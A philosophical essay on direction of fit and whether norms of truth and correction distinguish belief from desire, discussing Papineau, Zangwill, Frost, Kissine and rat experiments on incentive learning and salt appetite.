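A *subjective* reason is one that a person has in light of how things are from her point of view. A woman who believes that her building is on fire has a subjective reason to run outside even if there is no fire. In the case of the man who wants to commit murder out of curiosity, Gregory need only say that the man has some reason to do it from his own point of view, not that the murder ought to happen or that anything can be said for it. Some philosophers will think even this concedes too much to the man.

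The definition accounts for the depressed patients who were a problem for Smith's claim that desires dispose people to act. A woman who wants to see her friends but has no motivation still has a reason to ring them, so her state can count as a desire.

The condition "when p is not the case" is harder to interpret. Suppose someone has finished the milk without telling Maria, who still believes there is plenty. Her desire is now unmet, but from her point of view there is nothing to do. If subjective reasons depend on how things look to her, the empty carton doesn't give her one until she learns about it. Gregory could say that she already has the reason and can't yet see it, but then it would be less clear what makes the reason subjective. Or he could change the condition to "when she believes that p is not the case", which would define desire in terms of belief. That wouldn't be circular if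 he could define belief first.

### Truth and satisfaction

Sobel and Copp agree that different norms apply to beliefs and desires. People assess beliefs by norms about evidence and knowledge, and desires by norms of practical reason. But Sobel and Copp give two arguments that such norms could not be even part of what makes something a belief or a desire.

The first is directed at accounts that relate a state directly to the facts, for example by holding that one ought to believe that p only if p is the case, but can properly desire that p when it is not. If there is milk in the fridge, that fact both makes Tom's belief true and satisfies Maria's desire. Sobel and Copp argue that such an account assumes that beliefs can be true whereas desires can only be satisfied. But this is the difference that philosophers hoped direction of fit would explain. Zangwill had made the same point in 1998,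 when he remarked that such a view "just raises the problem of how to distinguish between truth and satisfaction".

Zangwill tries to avoid the problem by using only what he calls "horizontal" norms, which connect one state of mind with another, and leaving aside "vertical" relations between the mind and the world. His definitions mention experiences and intentions, but not truth or satisfaction. Sobel and Copp reply that this brings back the trouble with Smith's "perception with the content that not p". Zangwill now needs an experience that isn't a belief but that bears on other beliefs exactly as a belief would.

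Zangwill can fairly answer that the experience doesn't have to do everything a belief does. The driver who sees a mirage has no tendency to think that the road is wet, which was a problem for Smith. It is less of a problem for Zangwill, who needs only the claim that the mirage gives her a slight reason to think so, outweighed by her knowledge of hot roads. But it isn't obvious that a known illusion gives any reason at all. Once a juror learns that a witness was bribed to name the defendant, she may think that his testimony counts for nothing. If mirages are like that, Zangwill would have to say that an experience gives a reason for belief unless the person knows that it is misleading. Since knowing that involves believing it, his definition of belief would then depend on the notion of belief.

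Someone could also defend the direct account without falling back on horizontal norms. The rule "be in this state only if p" doesn't mention truth or satisfaction, only a state and p, which in Tom's case is about milk. So a defender could say that a match with the facts *counts* as truth when a state falls under this rule, and as satisfaction when a state doesn't fall under it but gives its holder reason to bring the match about. This seems to answer the objection as Sobel and Copp state it, but it doesn't explain why Tom's state falls under the rule and Maria's doesn't.

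### What makes the norm apply?

Sobel and Copp also argue that a state is subject to the norms of belief because it is a belief, not the other way around. They compare this to murder. If murder is wrong and some other killings are not, some non-moral difference between them must explain why. Similarly, if beliefs ought to track the world and desires need not, this must be because beliefs can or do track the world in a way that desires don't. They therefore think the more basic difference is descriptive.

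One might object that rules can make a thing what it is. If chess players replace a lost bishop with a button, the rules for moving it make it a bishop, whatever it is made of. But those rules apply to the button only because the players have agreed to treat it as a bishop. That agreement is an ordinary fact about the players, so even here the norm depends on something that isn't a norm, and nobody has made a similar agreement about beliefs.

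Zangwill has a better reply, although it gives up part of his original claim. In 1998 he held the *strong* view that having a belief or desire simply is being subject to certain norms. In 2005 he abandoned this for the *weak* view that a belief has a nature of its own, which explains why the norms apply, and that nothing could be a belief without being subject to them. Similarly, the angles of a triangle in a plane must add up to 180 degrees because of what a triangle is. But it is a triangle because it has three straight sides, not because its angles have that sum.

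The weak view avoids the objection by accepting its order of explanation, but it leaves the main question unanswered. Zangwill now says that the underlying nature of a belief is not normative, so the norms can help us recognise a belief, but we need another account of what makes it one. Gregory too maintains that his account survives both of Sobel and Copp's objections. But if reasons to change a belief apply because it is a belief, he also needs to explain what a belief is apart from those reasons.

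The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen raised a further objection to Zangwill's view. If norms follow from the non-normative nature of beliefs and desires, then some "ought" statements follow from "is" statements alone, contrary to the ban usually credited to Hume. Zangwill accepts the ban for morality but rejects it for rationality. He thinks that if a man is angry with his neighbour but doesn't believe she has done anything wrong, we can deduce that the man is irrational. He also thinks that if someone wills an end and believes that only a certain step will achieve it, we can deduce that, other things being equal, he ought to will the step. These inferences are plausible, but a defender of Hume's ban will say that they rely on an unstated premise about what rationality requires.

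### Is anything wrong with a harmless false belief?

In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) denies that believers are subject to norms just because they are believers, which everyone else in this debate so far accepts. He thinks that people often ought to seek the truth, but always for reasons that also apply to other activities. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, and Papineau has a personal interest in knowing when Tottenham Hotspur are playing. Drivers similarly have a moral duty to drive carefully, but nobody concludes that there is a special category of "automotive" norms. He had already argued in his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999) that norms of judgement derive from moral or personal values.

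Papineau thinks a norm of truth needs careful formulation. As Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi pointed out, the rule "you ought to believe p if and only if p" would absurdly require everyone to believe every truth. Papineau prefers Daniel Whiting's version, "you may believe p if and only if p", which forbids false beliefs and permits true ones without requiring them. This version is intelligible, but Papineau sees no reason to accept it as a norm in its own right.

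Papineau argues from cases in which a false belief does no harm. One man has a wrong opinion about the number of blades of grass on Papineau's lawn, never acts on it, and keeps it to himself. Another, John, comes from a family in which an untreatable cancer is common. He feels well, is confident that he doesn't have it, and doesn't take the test. He does have it, but his mistake spares him a good deal of misery and affects no one else. Papineau says that neither man has done anything wrong. If there were a special norm of truth, it would give John some reason to take the test, and we would have to ask how serious a false belief must be to outweigh his distress. Papineau finds this question odd. But he doubts that a norm that never weighs against anything bears on what John ought to do.

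We would still call both beliefs unjustified. Papineau compares this with calling a chess move the best. When we do that, we assume that winning is worthwhile. If a player doesn't care about the result and winning would badly upset his opponent, it doesn't follow that he ought to make the move. Similarly, when we call a belief unjustified, we assume that avoiding error is worthwhile, which is usually but not always true.

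Some philosophers reply that nobody could have beliefs without being guided by a norm of truth. Papineau answers by imagining a community of "schmelievers". Their perceptions produce states that guide their actions just as beliefs guide ours, but they recognise no general requirement that these states be true. Even if we refuse to call these states beliefs, he argues, it doesn't follow that the schmelievers are doing anything wrong. The fact that a society follows a rule, and even classifies people by whether they follow it, doesn't show that anyone ought to follow it.

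The examples of John and the lawn show that a *believer* may have done nothing wrong, but it is less clear that they show nothing is wrong with the *belief*. A clock that runs slow in an empty house is defective, although nobody has a duty to repair it. Papineau would probably say that "defective" here means only "inaccurate", just as he says that an "incorrect" belief is simply a false one. If so, falsity is a fault only in a thin sense that doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to do anything.

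Papineau also picks cases in which people lack evidence rather than ignore it. Suppose that John took the test, read the result, and went on believing that he was healthy. Most people would call this irrational even if it made him happier. Papineau accepts that human beings may be unable to stop responding to evidence they already have. But he maintains that if they could ignore it without losing anything of value, doing so would not be wrong. This is much harder to accept than his claim about the lawn, and Zangwill's norms are about how people should respond to experiences they already have.

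### How a norm could change a mind

Suppose that Papineau is wrong and that every false belief breaks a norm. Fred's belief about the rain is then at fault, but he can't use the norm to find that out. To apply the rule "believe that it will stay dry only if it will", he must first decide whether it will stay dry, and by then he already has a belief about it. Papineau credits this point to Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss. He replies that a norm of truth can guide people indirectly, through rules that they can follow without settling the question first, such as consulting an expert. Fred could check the forecast. But he will do so only if he cares about being right, and it will change his mind only if he responds to what he reads, whereas the norm applies to him regardless.

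Zangwill's horizontal norms depend even less on facts about the world, such as the weather. He allows that a brain in a vat, cut off from the world it seems to perceive, might be rational. It could believe exactly what its experiences gave it reason to believe, yet be wrong about almost everything around it.

Papineau gives a causal explanation of why people do respond to evidence. Beliefs help people choose actions that will get them what they want, but to do this they have to depend on how things are, not on how people would like them to be. Evolution therefore made responding to evidence a habit, like blinking. A man who could win a bet by keeping his eyes open will blink anyway when something flies at his face, although he ought not to. The habit of responding to evidence works without a norm, and a schmeliever who walked out into the rain would stop thinking it was dry as quickly as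 anyone else.

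## Does direction of fit explain why falsity counts against a belief, or only restate it?

Papineau's comparison with blinking explains why someone who walks out into the rain stops thinking it is dry without mentioning direction of fit, so it is unclear what direction of fit adds. People usually explain why a false belief is mistaken and an unmet desire isn't by saying that belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit. But this means that when a belief and the world disagree, the belief ought to change, which repeats that the false belief is mistaken. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* sets out the common thought that false beliefs are defective and unsatisfied desires are not, "presumably because beliefs, but not desires, must represent the world accurately". If "must" only means that inaccuracy is a defect in a belief, this reason restates the fact it was supposed to explain.

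The usual answer would be informative if people could identify a state's direction of fit without already knowing whether falsity counts against it. One test is to look for states that have the same direction of fit as belief but that nobody has to give up when they are false.

### Assuming and fantasizing

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, named several such states. Someone who hypothesizes, assumes or fantasizes that p treats p as a description of how things are and not as something to bring about, which makes these attitudes like belief and unlike desire. But a mathematician can assume that the square root of 2 is a ratio of two whole numbers in order to derive a contradiction. She knows that her assumption is false and has no reason to drop it before the proof is finished. A man on a bus who daydreams that he is captaining England doesn't have to stop when he notices that he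 is on a bus.

In *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, Archer concludes that philosophers have confused direction of fit with aim. Assumptions and fantasies have the same direction of fit as beliefs, but they don't need to be revised when they're false. So the need to revise a false belief can't come from its direction of fit. Archer thinks it comes from belief's aim, truth, which assumptions and fantasies don't share.

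If "mind-to-world" means only that a state presents p as being so, daydreams have that direction too, so it doesn't explain why falsity counts against a belief. A defender of direction of fit could reasonably reserve the term for states that have to match the facts, which excludes daydreams. But then falsity counts against mind-to-world states by definition, so calling belief one of them restates the fact instead of explaining it.

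Archer considers a different defence, on which the test is whether a state is correct rather than whether the person should revise it. The mathematician's assumption may be incorrect even though she has good reason to keep it. But this doesn't help with daydreams, since the man on the bus isn't making any kind of error.

Belief's motivational role doesn't set it apart from other attitudes either. O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, quotes Velleman's statement of a view that Velleman rejects. On this view, a belief is any state that disposes someone to act in ways that would satisfy his desires if its content were true. A child who pretends that the sofa is a boat and wants to stay dry will keep her feet off the carpet, which would keep her dry if the sofa were a boat. Shah and Velleman similarly hold that assuming and supposing have the same motivational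 role as believing.

Archer's own proposal is that direction of fit concerns inference. Someone who believes that the office door is shut, and that Professor Smith is away if it is shut, can validly infer that Smith is away. They can't infer this from the command "Shut the office door!", because the command is consistent with the door being open. The same is true of a desire that the door be shut. But a fan pretending to be Harry Potter can validly infer that Voldemort killed his parents from the premises that he is Harry Potter and that, if he is, Voldemort killed his parents. He believes neither that he is Harry Potter nor that Voldemort killed his parents, though the conclusion would be true if the premises were.

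According to Archer, a state has belief's direction of fit if it can figure in ordinary valid inferences, where the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. The commands "Fight for freedom or acquiesce to authoritarianism!" and "Do not acquiesce!" also seem to lead to "Fight for freedom!", but this inference guarantees only that anyone who obeys the first two commands also obeys the third. Archer's definition gives direction of fit an independent meaning, but it no longer implies anything about what ought to happen to a belief when it is false.

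### What does it mean for a belief to aim at truth?

If Archer is right, the explanation of why falsity counts against a belief has to come from belief's aim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* also treats this aim and direction of fit as different properties. But "aim" is another metaphor, which philosophers have explained in terms of intentions, norms and biological functions.

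*The Similarity Hypothesis in Metaethics* describes the version that appeals to intentions. To believe p is to accept p with the intention of accepting it if and only if it is true. Someone who imagines or supposes that p also accepts it in some sense, but for another purpose, such as amusement. This intention resembles Humberstone's background intention and has a similar drawback, since only beliefs formed in conscious deliberation seem to come with it. In *Aims and Exclusivity*, Sullivan-Bissett reports supporters' reply that the believer's intentions supply the aim in deliberation, while mechanisms that regulate beliefs for truth supply it elsewhere. The aim of most beliefs is then a matter of function.

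On the normative version, a belief is correct if and only if it is true. This fits perceptual beliefs and daydreams equally well, but it mostly restates that falsity counts against a belief rather than explaining why.

Supporters of the normative version usually add that a desire is correct if and only if its object is good or desirable. A desire can then be incorrect, but not merely because it is unmet. Stephen Darwall, whose argument *The Similarity Hypothesis in Metaethics* examines, thinks that an important difference between belief and desire remains. The *formal* aim of chess is to win, as in most games, and its *substantive* aim is to checkmate the opposing king, which is what winning at chess consists in. Truth is a substantive aim for belief, but desirability is only a formal aim for desire, because calling something desirable doesn't specify what makes it worth desiring.

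If Darwall is right, establishing whether p is true settles whether to believe it but leaves entirely open whether to want it. This describes the asymmetry between belief and desire more precisely than talk of fit does. It also suggests that an unmet desire is the wrong thing to compare with a false belief.

### What is the counterpart of a false belief?

Frost also thinks that philosophers have compared the wrong things. He argues in the *Philosophical Review* (2014) that no single relation between mind and world holds for both belief and desire. The image of two directions is attractive because it suggests that there is such a relation, "ought to fit", with a place for the mind and a place for the world. Putting the mind first gives belief, and putting the world first gives desire. Since two things can stand in only two orders, this would explain why thought comes in exactly two basic kinds,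 theoretical and practical, but only if the relation is the same in both cases.

One difference is that the demand on belief always has something to apply to. Anscombe described a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. If an intention sets a standard for an action, the action here should be buying shark tackle. But he never even starts to buy any, so there is no purchase to criticise for failing to fit his intention. Any belief he has about Oxford's shops, however, is either true or false.

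The word "ought" causes a further problem. Frost imagines someone who can't get into last year's jeans and complains that they ought to fit. Unless the jeans have shrunk or were badly made, this is petulant, because jeans can't notice and correct a mismatch, as a believer can by changing her mind. On the practical side, only the agent can do anything comparable, and she does it by acting. So the agent's own action is what ought to fit her intention, and Frost denies that this action belongs to a world outside the mind in the way that the milk in the fridge is outside Tom's mind.

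Frost concludes that Anscombe was comparing a state with an event. A false belief is a mistaken state that lasts as long as the person holds it, whereas a mistake in performance is something a person does. In one of Anscombe's examples, a man says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. Frost points out that the man need not have any false belief about which button is which, because his thumb may have slipped. His action is a mistake because it doesn't match what he meant to do.

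On this reading, the world also shows people their practical mistakes, as when the man looks down and sees his thumb on Button B. The counterpart of a false belief is a botched action, not an unmet desire.

Defenders of the Humean theory can reply that their argument requires only that belief and desire differ in some way, not that they be exact opposites. But in saying so, they concede that direction of fit is a label for a difference that something else explains.

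They can also defend the contrast between mind and world with the traditional view that nobody can desire what she already has. A man who has given up smoking can't want to give it up, so what people desire is always outside them in some sense. But that sense seems too weak to answer Frost. An anxious man who wants to feel calm doesn't have that calm yet, but it would be a state of his own mind.

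### Tomorrow's rain

Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, offers a case in which it is hard to tell whether the attitude or the world has failed, even if the two directions are not mirror images. Suppose that Ann believes it will rain tomorrow, Ben wants it to rain tomorrow, and it stays dry. Both were waiting for rain that didn't come. Searle would say that Ann's belief was responsible for matching the weather, whereas the weather was responsible for matching Ben's desire. Kissine asks what this difference means, given that the same dry weather matched neither the belief nor the desire.

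Searle also says that Ann can put things right by changing her mind, and Ben can't. But by the next evening neither of them is in the same state. Ann no longer believes that it rained, and Ben can only regret that it was dry, because the day is over. The difference is that only Ann has to admit that she was wrong. Kissine grants that Searle correctly describes how rational people behave when they discover such failures, but says this doesn't explain what the difference is.

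A causal account also has problems. Velleman once proposed that a belief is caused by what it represents, whereas a choice causes what it represents. Frost objects that tomorrow's rain can't cause today's belief unless effects can come before their causes. Some beliefs also help cause what they represent, such as someone's belief that she is a failure.

Kissine's solution is to look for a different cause. On his account, a belief is fully satisfied only if the facts match it and the right sort of causal connection produced it. A belief about the future can be caused by something that might bring the event about, or by an effect of such a thing. Low pressure can bring rain and also makes a barometer fall, so Ann's belief that it will rain has a suitable cause if she formed it by looking at a falling barometer. A desire doesn't need any such connection. Any rain would satisfy Ben's desire for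 rain, whatever had made him want it.

This difference is real, and it explains why a rising barometer should make Ann reconsider overnight while Ben goes on hoping. But it doesn't explain why her belief was mistaken. She may have read a reliable barometer correctly and still been wrong. Someone else might have concluded from a coin toss that it would stay dry and been right, even though that belief had no suitable causal connection to the weather. Kissine separates the truth of a belief from its full satisfaction and doesn't make truth depend on the causal condition. So the condition bears on whether Ann had good grounds, not on whether her belief was false.

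### What would an explanation need?

Any explanation of how the world changes beliefs would still include a causal connection from facts to beliefs. Without one, the facts can't change a belief except by accident. But the connection isn't enough, since a footprint also depends on the foot that made it and is never revised. There must also be a mechanism that compares the belief with incoming information and responds when they don't match.

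Comparing two values doesn't determine which one a mechanism will change. Suppose a device stores the number 20 and its temperature sensor reads 17. If an engineer uses the difference to control a boiler, the device heats the room until the sensor reads 20. If she uses it to update the memory, the device replaces the 20 with 17. The stored number is a target in the first case and a record in the second, although the numbers and the comparison are the same. To understand why the device works one way and not the other, we have to know why she built it that way.

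Natural selection can supply a similar kind of reason for animals, which nobody designed. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan and Papineau have used biological functions to explain what beliefs and desires are. On this approach, a trait's function is the effect that helped ancestors with the trait survive and reproduce, which helps explain why animals still have it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function.

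A squirrel buries an acorn under an oak. Seeing and handling the acorn leaves a memory of the place, which guides the squirrel back when it is hungry. But a jay has taken the acorn. The squirrel digs and finds only earth, the memory fades, and the squirrel tries another spot, still hungry. Squirrels that kept returning to an empty hole would have wasted time and energy, and squirrels that lost their appetite whenever they found one would have starved.

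The two states also have different functions. In Papineau's version, a belief is true in the circumstances where the actions it prompts will satisfy the animal's desires, and a desire is satisfied by the result it has the function of bringing about. The squirrel's memory is true if there is an acorn under the oak, because digging there will then get it food. Its hunger is satisfied when it eats. Truth is therefore a condition that has to hold for the memory to help, while satisfaction is the outcome that the hunger exists to produce. The two are not mirror images, which agrees with Frost, and this account distinguishes them without using the idea of fit.

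This account is incomplete, because the child pretending that the sofa is a boat also acts in ways that would succeed if it were one. The account also has to include how evidence controls the state, not only what the state makes the animal do. Evidence does control the squirrel's memory, since finding an empty hole changes it.

### Where the functional account falls short

The functional account does explain something about revision. It explains why finding an empty hole tends to end the squirrel's memory and not its hunger, without appealing to direction of fit. But it doesn't fully escape the problem Smith had with perception, because the squirrel's brain compares the memory with signals from its paws, not with the hole itself. If those signals already count as beliefs about the hole, the account assumes the kind of state it was meant to explain. Its defenders can reply that nerve signals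 are simpler than beliefs and that selection explains why these signals control memory. That seems right for squirrels, but it is harder to apply to a person weighing testimony or a scientific theory.

It is also uncertain how closely selection ties beliefs to truth. Suppose a squirrel loses one unit of energy by running from a rustle, and a hundred by staying put when the rustle is a fox. It should run whenever the chance of a fox is greater than one in a hundred. If one rustle in twenty comes from a fox, it does best to run every time. If running means it believes there is a fox, selection has favoured a habit of belief that is wrong nineteen times out of twenty. A defender can say that the squirrel believes only that there might be a fox and is sensibly cautious. But this already assumes a distinction between what the squirrel believes and how much it minds being eaten, which the account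 was supposed to provide.

Human belief is not always well regulated for truth either. In *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti draw on psychological research to argue that some beliefs are a problem for the claim that belief by its nature aims at truth. The functional account can allow for such beliefs more easily than an account that requires every believer to intend to believe only truths, since a mechanism can often fail to perform its function. The functional account supports a general tendency to revise beliefs, with many exceptions.

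Selection acts on desires as well as beliefs, as the fatal taste for poisonous berries showed, so here there is no asymmetry to explain. It shaped the squirrel's memory and appetite together, since neither would have been useful without the other. An accurate memory of where the acorns are serves any goal involving acorns, as the thieving jay's success shows, but the wide usefulness of true beliefs doesn't exempt desires from selection.

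The functional account is weakest on fault, which is the sense Platts and Searle had in mind. When the squirrel digs in an empty hole, its memory has failed to lead it to food. But if the squirrel finds no food anywhere, its hunger has also failed to do what hunger is for. If failing to perform a function were a fault, the hunger would be at fault too. Something can also fail to perform its function without being defective. Almost no sperm cells fertilise an egg, and most of those that fail have nothing wrong with them. The squirrel's memory may also have been working perfectly, since the squirrel had no way of knowing about the jay.

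Someone could answer that only the memory has to match the facts to do its job. This is true on Papineau's account, and it gives a clear sense in which the memory is false and the hunger isn't, but it doesn't show that the falsity is a fault in any further sense. Frost doubts that selection can supply the standard, because a false belief sometimes helps an animal to survive. Millikan can reply that a function belongs to a type of state and depends on what helped in the past, so one lucky error doesn't change it. Even so, *The Similarity Hypothesis in Metaethics* questions how functions that arose by selection could give anyone a reason to believe anything. If jealousy once helped people to keep their partners, it doesn't follow that anyone now has a reason to be jealous. More generally, *Transparence, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief* (2014) judges that it has so far proved extremely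 difficult to find a theory of belief that fits the science and also explains the norms.

How much this matters depends on what people mean when they call a false belief faulty. If they mean only that it is false, the functional account is mostly sufficient, because it explains what makes the squirrel's memory false and why its hunger can't be false. If they mean that the believer ought to have believed otherwise, or has a reason to change her mind even when the error is harmless, neither biological function nor direction of fit explains why. Saying that her belief has the mind-to-world direction then only repeats that she ought to change it.

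## Can experience correct a desire?

Learning a fact can end an instrumental desire, as when Maria found out that the shop was closed and stopped wanting to walk there. But Hume blamed the false belief behind such a desire, not the desire itself. In one of his examples, he wants to eat a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent. Once someone convinces him that it doesn't, he stops wanting it, though he wants delicious things as much as before.

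The philosopher Peter Railton gives experience a larger role. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a blog post about his work, reports his view that a desire is "a compound, dynamic state" that includes expectations about the thing desired. Someone who wants to try an exotic fruit expects a new and pleasant taste, and the desire weakens if the fruit disappoints. The post objects that this sounds like a purely instrumental desire. On that reading, the person wanted the new and pleasant taste, and the disappointment only showed that this fruit doesn't provide it.

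The objection is reasonable but easy to overuse. If we call a desire instrumental whenever disappointment weakens it, then by definition no experience could correct a final desire. We need a separate test for final desires, such as whether someone would still want the thing if she knew it would bring her nothing else. A father's desire for his daughter to be happy after his death passes this test, since he will never find out whether she is. Someone who wants fame may not know whether she would still want it if it brought her nothing else. Animals can't tell us either, but experimenters can control exactly what an animal has experienced before they measure what it wants.

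### Rats that had to taste the drink first

In the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied how rats come to value food and drink. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) reported a typical pair of experiments in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*. For six days, the rats had almost no water one day and as much as they wanted the next. Half tasted a flavoured drink on the thirsty days, and the other half on the days when they weren't thirsty. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink.

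After the last training session, the experimenters let half of each group drink their fill of water. The next day they gave every rat half an hour with the lever, but this time pressing it produced nothing. So the rats couldn't find out during the test what the drink would now be like, and how much they pressed had to depend on what they had already learned. The table shows their presses as a percentage of those in the last training session.

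| When the rats first tasted the drink | When they took the test | Presses |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Each group had only eight rats, and the one reliable difference was between the group at 40 per cent and the other three. The rats that had only ever tasted this drink while thirsty kept working for it as if they were still thirsty, even after drinking their fill. Older theories of motivation predicted that any rat that had drunk its fill would press less. These rats had missed what Dickinson calls *incentive learning*, finding out through direct contact how much something is worth in a particular bodily state.

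In a further experiment, rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. They had tasted one drink when thirsty and the other when not. After drinking their fill of water, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had tasted when not thirsty. This suggests they had learned something about that particular drink and knew which action produced it, rather than just being sluggish from the water.

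Balleine had already found the same pattern with hunger and food pellets, and Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues later replicated it in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. The pattern also holds in the other direction. According to a review by Burton and Balleine (2022), *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learn to press for food when they aren't hungry don't press more when they become hungry, unless they have already eaten that food while hungry.

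Tasting the drink seems to have given the rats a new belief without correcting their desire for it. Some rats tasted it when they weren't thirsty and took the test when they were, and they pressed about as much as the other thirsty rats. If the tasting had taught them that the drink wasn't worth wanting, they should have pressed less. They seem to have learned instead that the drink isn't worth much to a rat that isn't thirsty, which doesn't make their strong desire for it when thirsty a mistake. They remembered what they had learned through several days of training and acted on it only when it applied, which is how we would expect them to use a belief.

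If any rats made a mistake, it was those that pressed at 107 per cent for a drink they no longer had much use for. When the lever worked again, the rats that weren't thirsty pressed at 71 and 77 per cent of their training rate, compared with 85 and 96 per cent for the thirsty groups. A Humean can say that the rats had falsely expected the drink to be as good as before, which is the kind of error Hume allowed for. Someone else could say that their mistake was simply wanting the drink too much. The experiment doesn't show which reading is right, because the only measure of how good the rats expected the drink to be was how hard they worked for it.

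### A sudden taste for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that a want can also change before an animal has tasted anything new. They fitted twelve rats with mouth tubes to deliver a solution about three times as salty as the sea, which rats won't usually drink. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound before each squirt of salt solution. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

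After at least fifty of these pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory rats normally never lack salt, so this state was new to them. The next day the levers appeared without any solution. The first time the salt lever slid out, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, although every earlier squirt of salt had disgusted them. They became no keener on the other two levers. They didn't taste the salt solution again until later that day, and then they mostly reacted as rats do to pleasant tastes.

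Robinson and Berridge describe the change using a model that Berridge and others had published in 2009. Leaving aside a term for later rewards, the attraction of a cue at a given moment is

r + log κ

where r is the value the animal has learned from past experience and κ represents its present bodily state. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only the learned value counts. If r is −2 and a lack of salt raises log κ to 5, the attraction becomes +3 without any change in r. Since the sugar lever became no more attractive, κ can't simply increase the appeal of everything. The rats must have remembered that this lever led to a salty taste, and not only that it led to something bad.

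That memory was accurate before and after the injections. Only the rats' bodies had changed, so contact with the world didn't revise this want. Nothing suggests that their earlier aversion had been a mistake, either. The new want replaced the old one while the rats were short of salt. Several days later, when their sodium levels were back to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the very salty solution since the day of the test.

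This doesn't by itself support Hume, because beliefs can also change without having been mistaken. When the rain stops, someone who correctly believed that it was raining comes to believe that it is dry. Similarly, a philosopher who thinks desires can be accurate or inaccurate could say that salt became good for the rats overnight and their attraction to it changed to match.

The two sets of experiments may also have measured different things. Burton and Balleine distinguish an animal's response to a cue, which can shift immediately with its bodily state, from an action it performs to get a result, which usually can't. Robinson and Berridge similarly think the lever worked as it did because it was a distinctive cue for salt. Approaching a lever is some evidence of wanting, but someone who thinks of desires as guiding planned action may say the rats were attracted to the lever without yet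 desiring salt.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

A desire can be mistaken only if there is something for it to be right or wrong about. Gregory first defined desires as states that give people reason to change the world. He later proposed, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, that to desire to do something just is to believe that you have a *normative reason* to do it, meaning that something counts in favour of doing it. For example, if he wants to read Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, he believes he has some reason to read it, perhaps that it will be fun. The reason needn't be a moral one, and he may have better reasons to do something else.

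On this view, a desire is false if the person has no such reason, and evidence can correct it like any other belief. Gregory counts this as an advantage, because people do seem to change their desires in response to evidence. Someone who wants to vote Conservative may stop wanting to when she learns there are no good reasons to do so. Someone whose friend offers him a spare plane ticket to China decides whether he wants it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather.

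A Humean can accept all of this and explain it the way Hume explained the fruit. The man with the ticket already wants good food and interesting sights, and he is working out whether he would find them in China. The voter presumably wants lower taxes or better schools and has changed her mind about which party would provide them. A case would support Gregory's view over Hume's only if the evidence changed what a person wanted for its own sake.

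Hunger is another problem, because it doesn't seem to be a belief about anything. Gregory replies that the word "hunger" covers both a feeling in the abdomen and a desire to eat, which usually occur together. But someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat, and people often want dessert when they are no longer hungry. He can therefore say that the desire to eat is a belief but the feeling isn't, and that people usually take the feeling to be a reason for eating.

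His answer about addiction is less convincing. He imagines Amy, who has been addicted to heroin for years and strongly craves it, although she thinks she has very little reason to take it. One of his suggestions is that she has only a weak desire for the drug, which motivates her far more than it should. Another is that a primitive drive moves her, rather than a desire. Either might be true of some addicts. But if every strong craving that persists despite the person's beliefs about reasons counts as a drive, the claim that desires respond to evidence about reasons is in danger of becoming true by definition.

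Gregory similarly suggests that a cat may have some minimal grasp of what counts in favour of an action, or may have drives and no desires. If rats have only drives, the lever experiments don't show whether experience can correct a desire. If they have beliefs about reasons, the rats that kept working for a drink they no longer needed may have had a false belief, which tasting the drink beforehand would have prevented.

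### Desires as appearances of the good

Other philosophers compare desire to perception rather than belief. On their view, to want something is for it to seem good, much as a stick half in water seems bent. Baker (2014) opposes this view in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, but explains why it is attractive. An illusion can persist after someone knows it is one, just as a smoker can go on wanting a cigarette after deciding that smoking is worthless. The view also gives a simple account of how a final desire (wanting something for its own sake) could be mistaken, since the thing wanted could seem good when it isn't.

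Gregory thinks that this makes desires too much like illusions. He describes seeing a trailer that made a remake of *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling and another that made *The King's Speech* look very dull. Reviews and friends had told him that the first film was terrible and the second excellent, and he wanted to see the second much more. Testimony can't make a stick in water look straight, he argues, but it can change what someone wants. The smoker seems to show the opposite, since her craving persists despite what she knows. Some desires may be like beliefs in this respect and others like appearances. A Humean could also say that Gregory had wanted to see a good film all along and that his friends told him which one was good.

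Baker himself argues against the idea that wanting something involves representing it as good. Small children and animals want things, but it isn't clear that they can think of anything as good, which seems to require more than pursuing some things and avoiding others. He also argues that "I believe it is raining, but it is false that it is raining" is hard to make sense of, because believing something means taking it to be true. By contrast, "Smoking is not at all good, but I desire to smoke" may sound irrational but is still understandable.

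Someone who compares desires to appearances can answer the second point, since "the stick looks bent, but it isn't" also makes sense. Baker grants this but points out that "Smoking is not at all good, but I intend to smoke" isn't a contradiction either, and an intention is supposed to be more like a judgement than an appearance. He concludes that neither side clearly does better at explaining how people can reason about what to do. The rival view explains mistaken ends more simply, but only by assuming a necessary connection between motivation and value that Humeans don't need.

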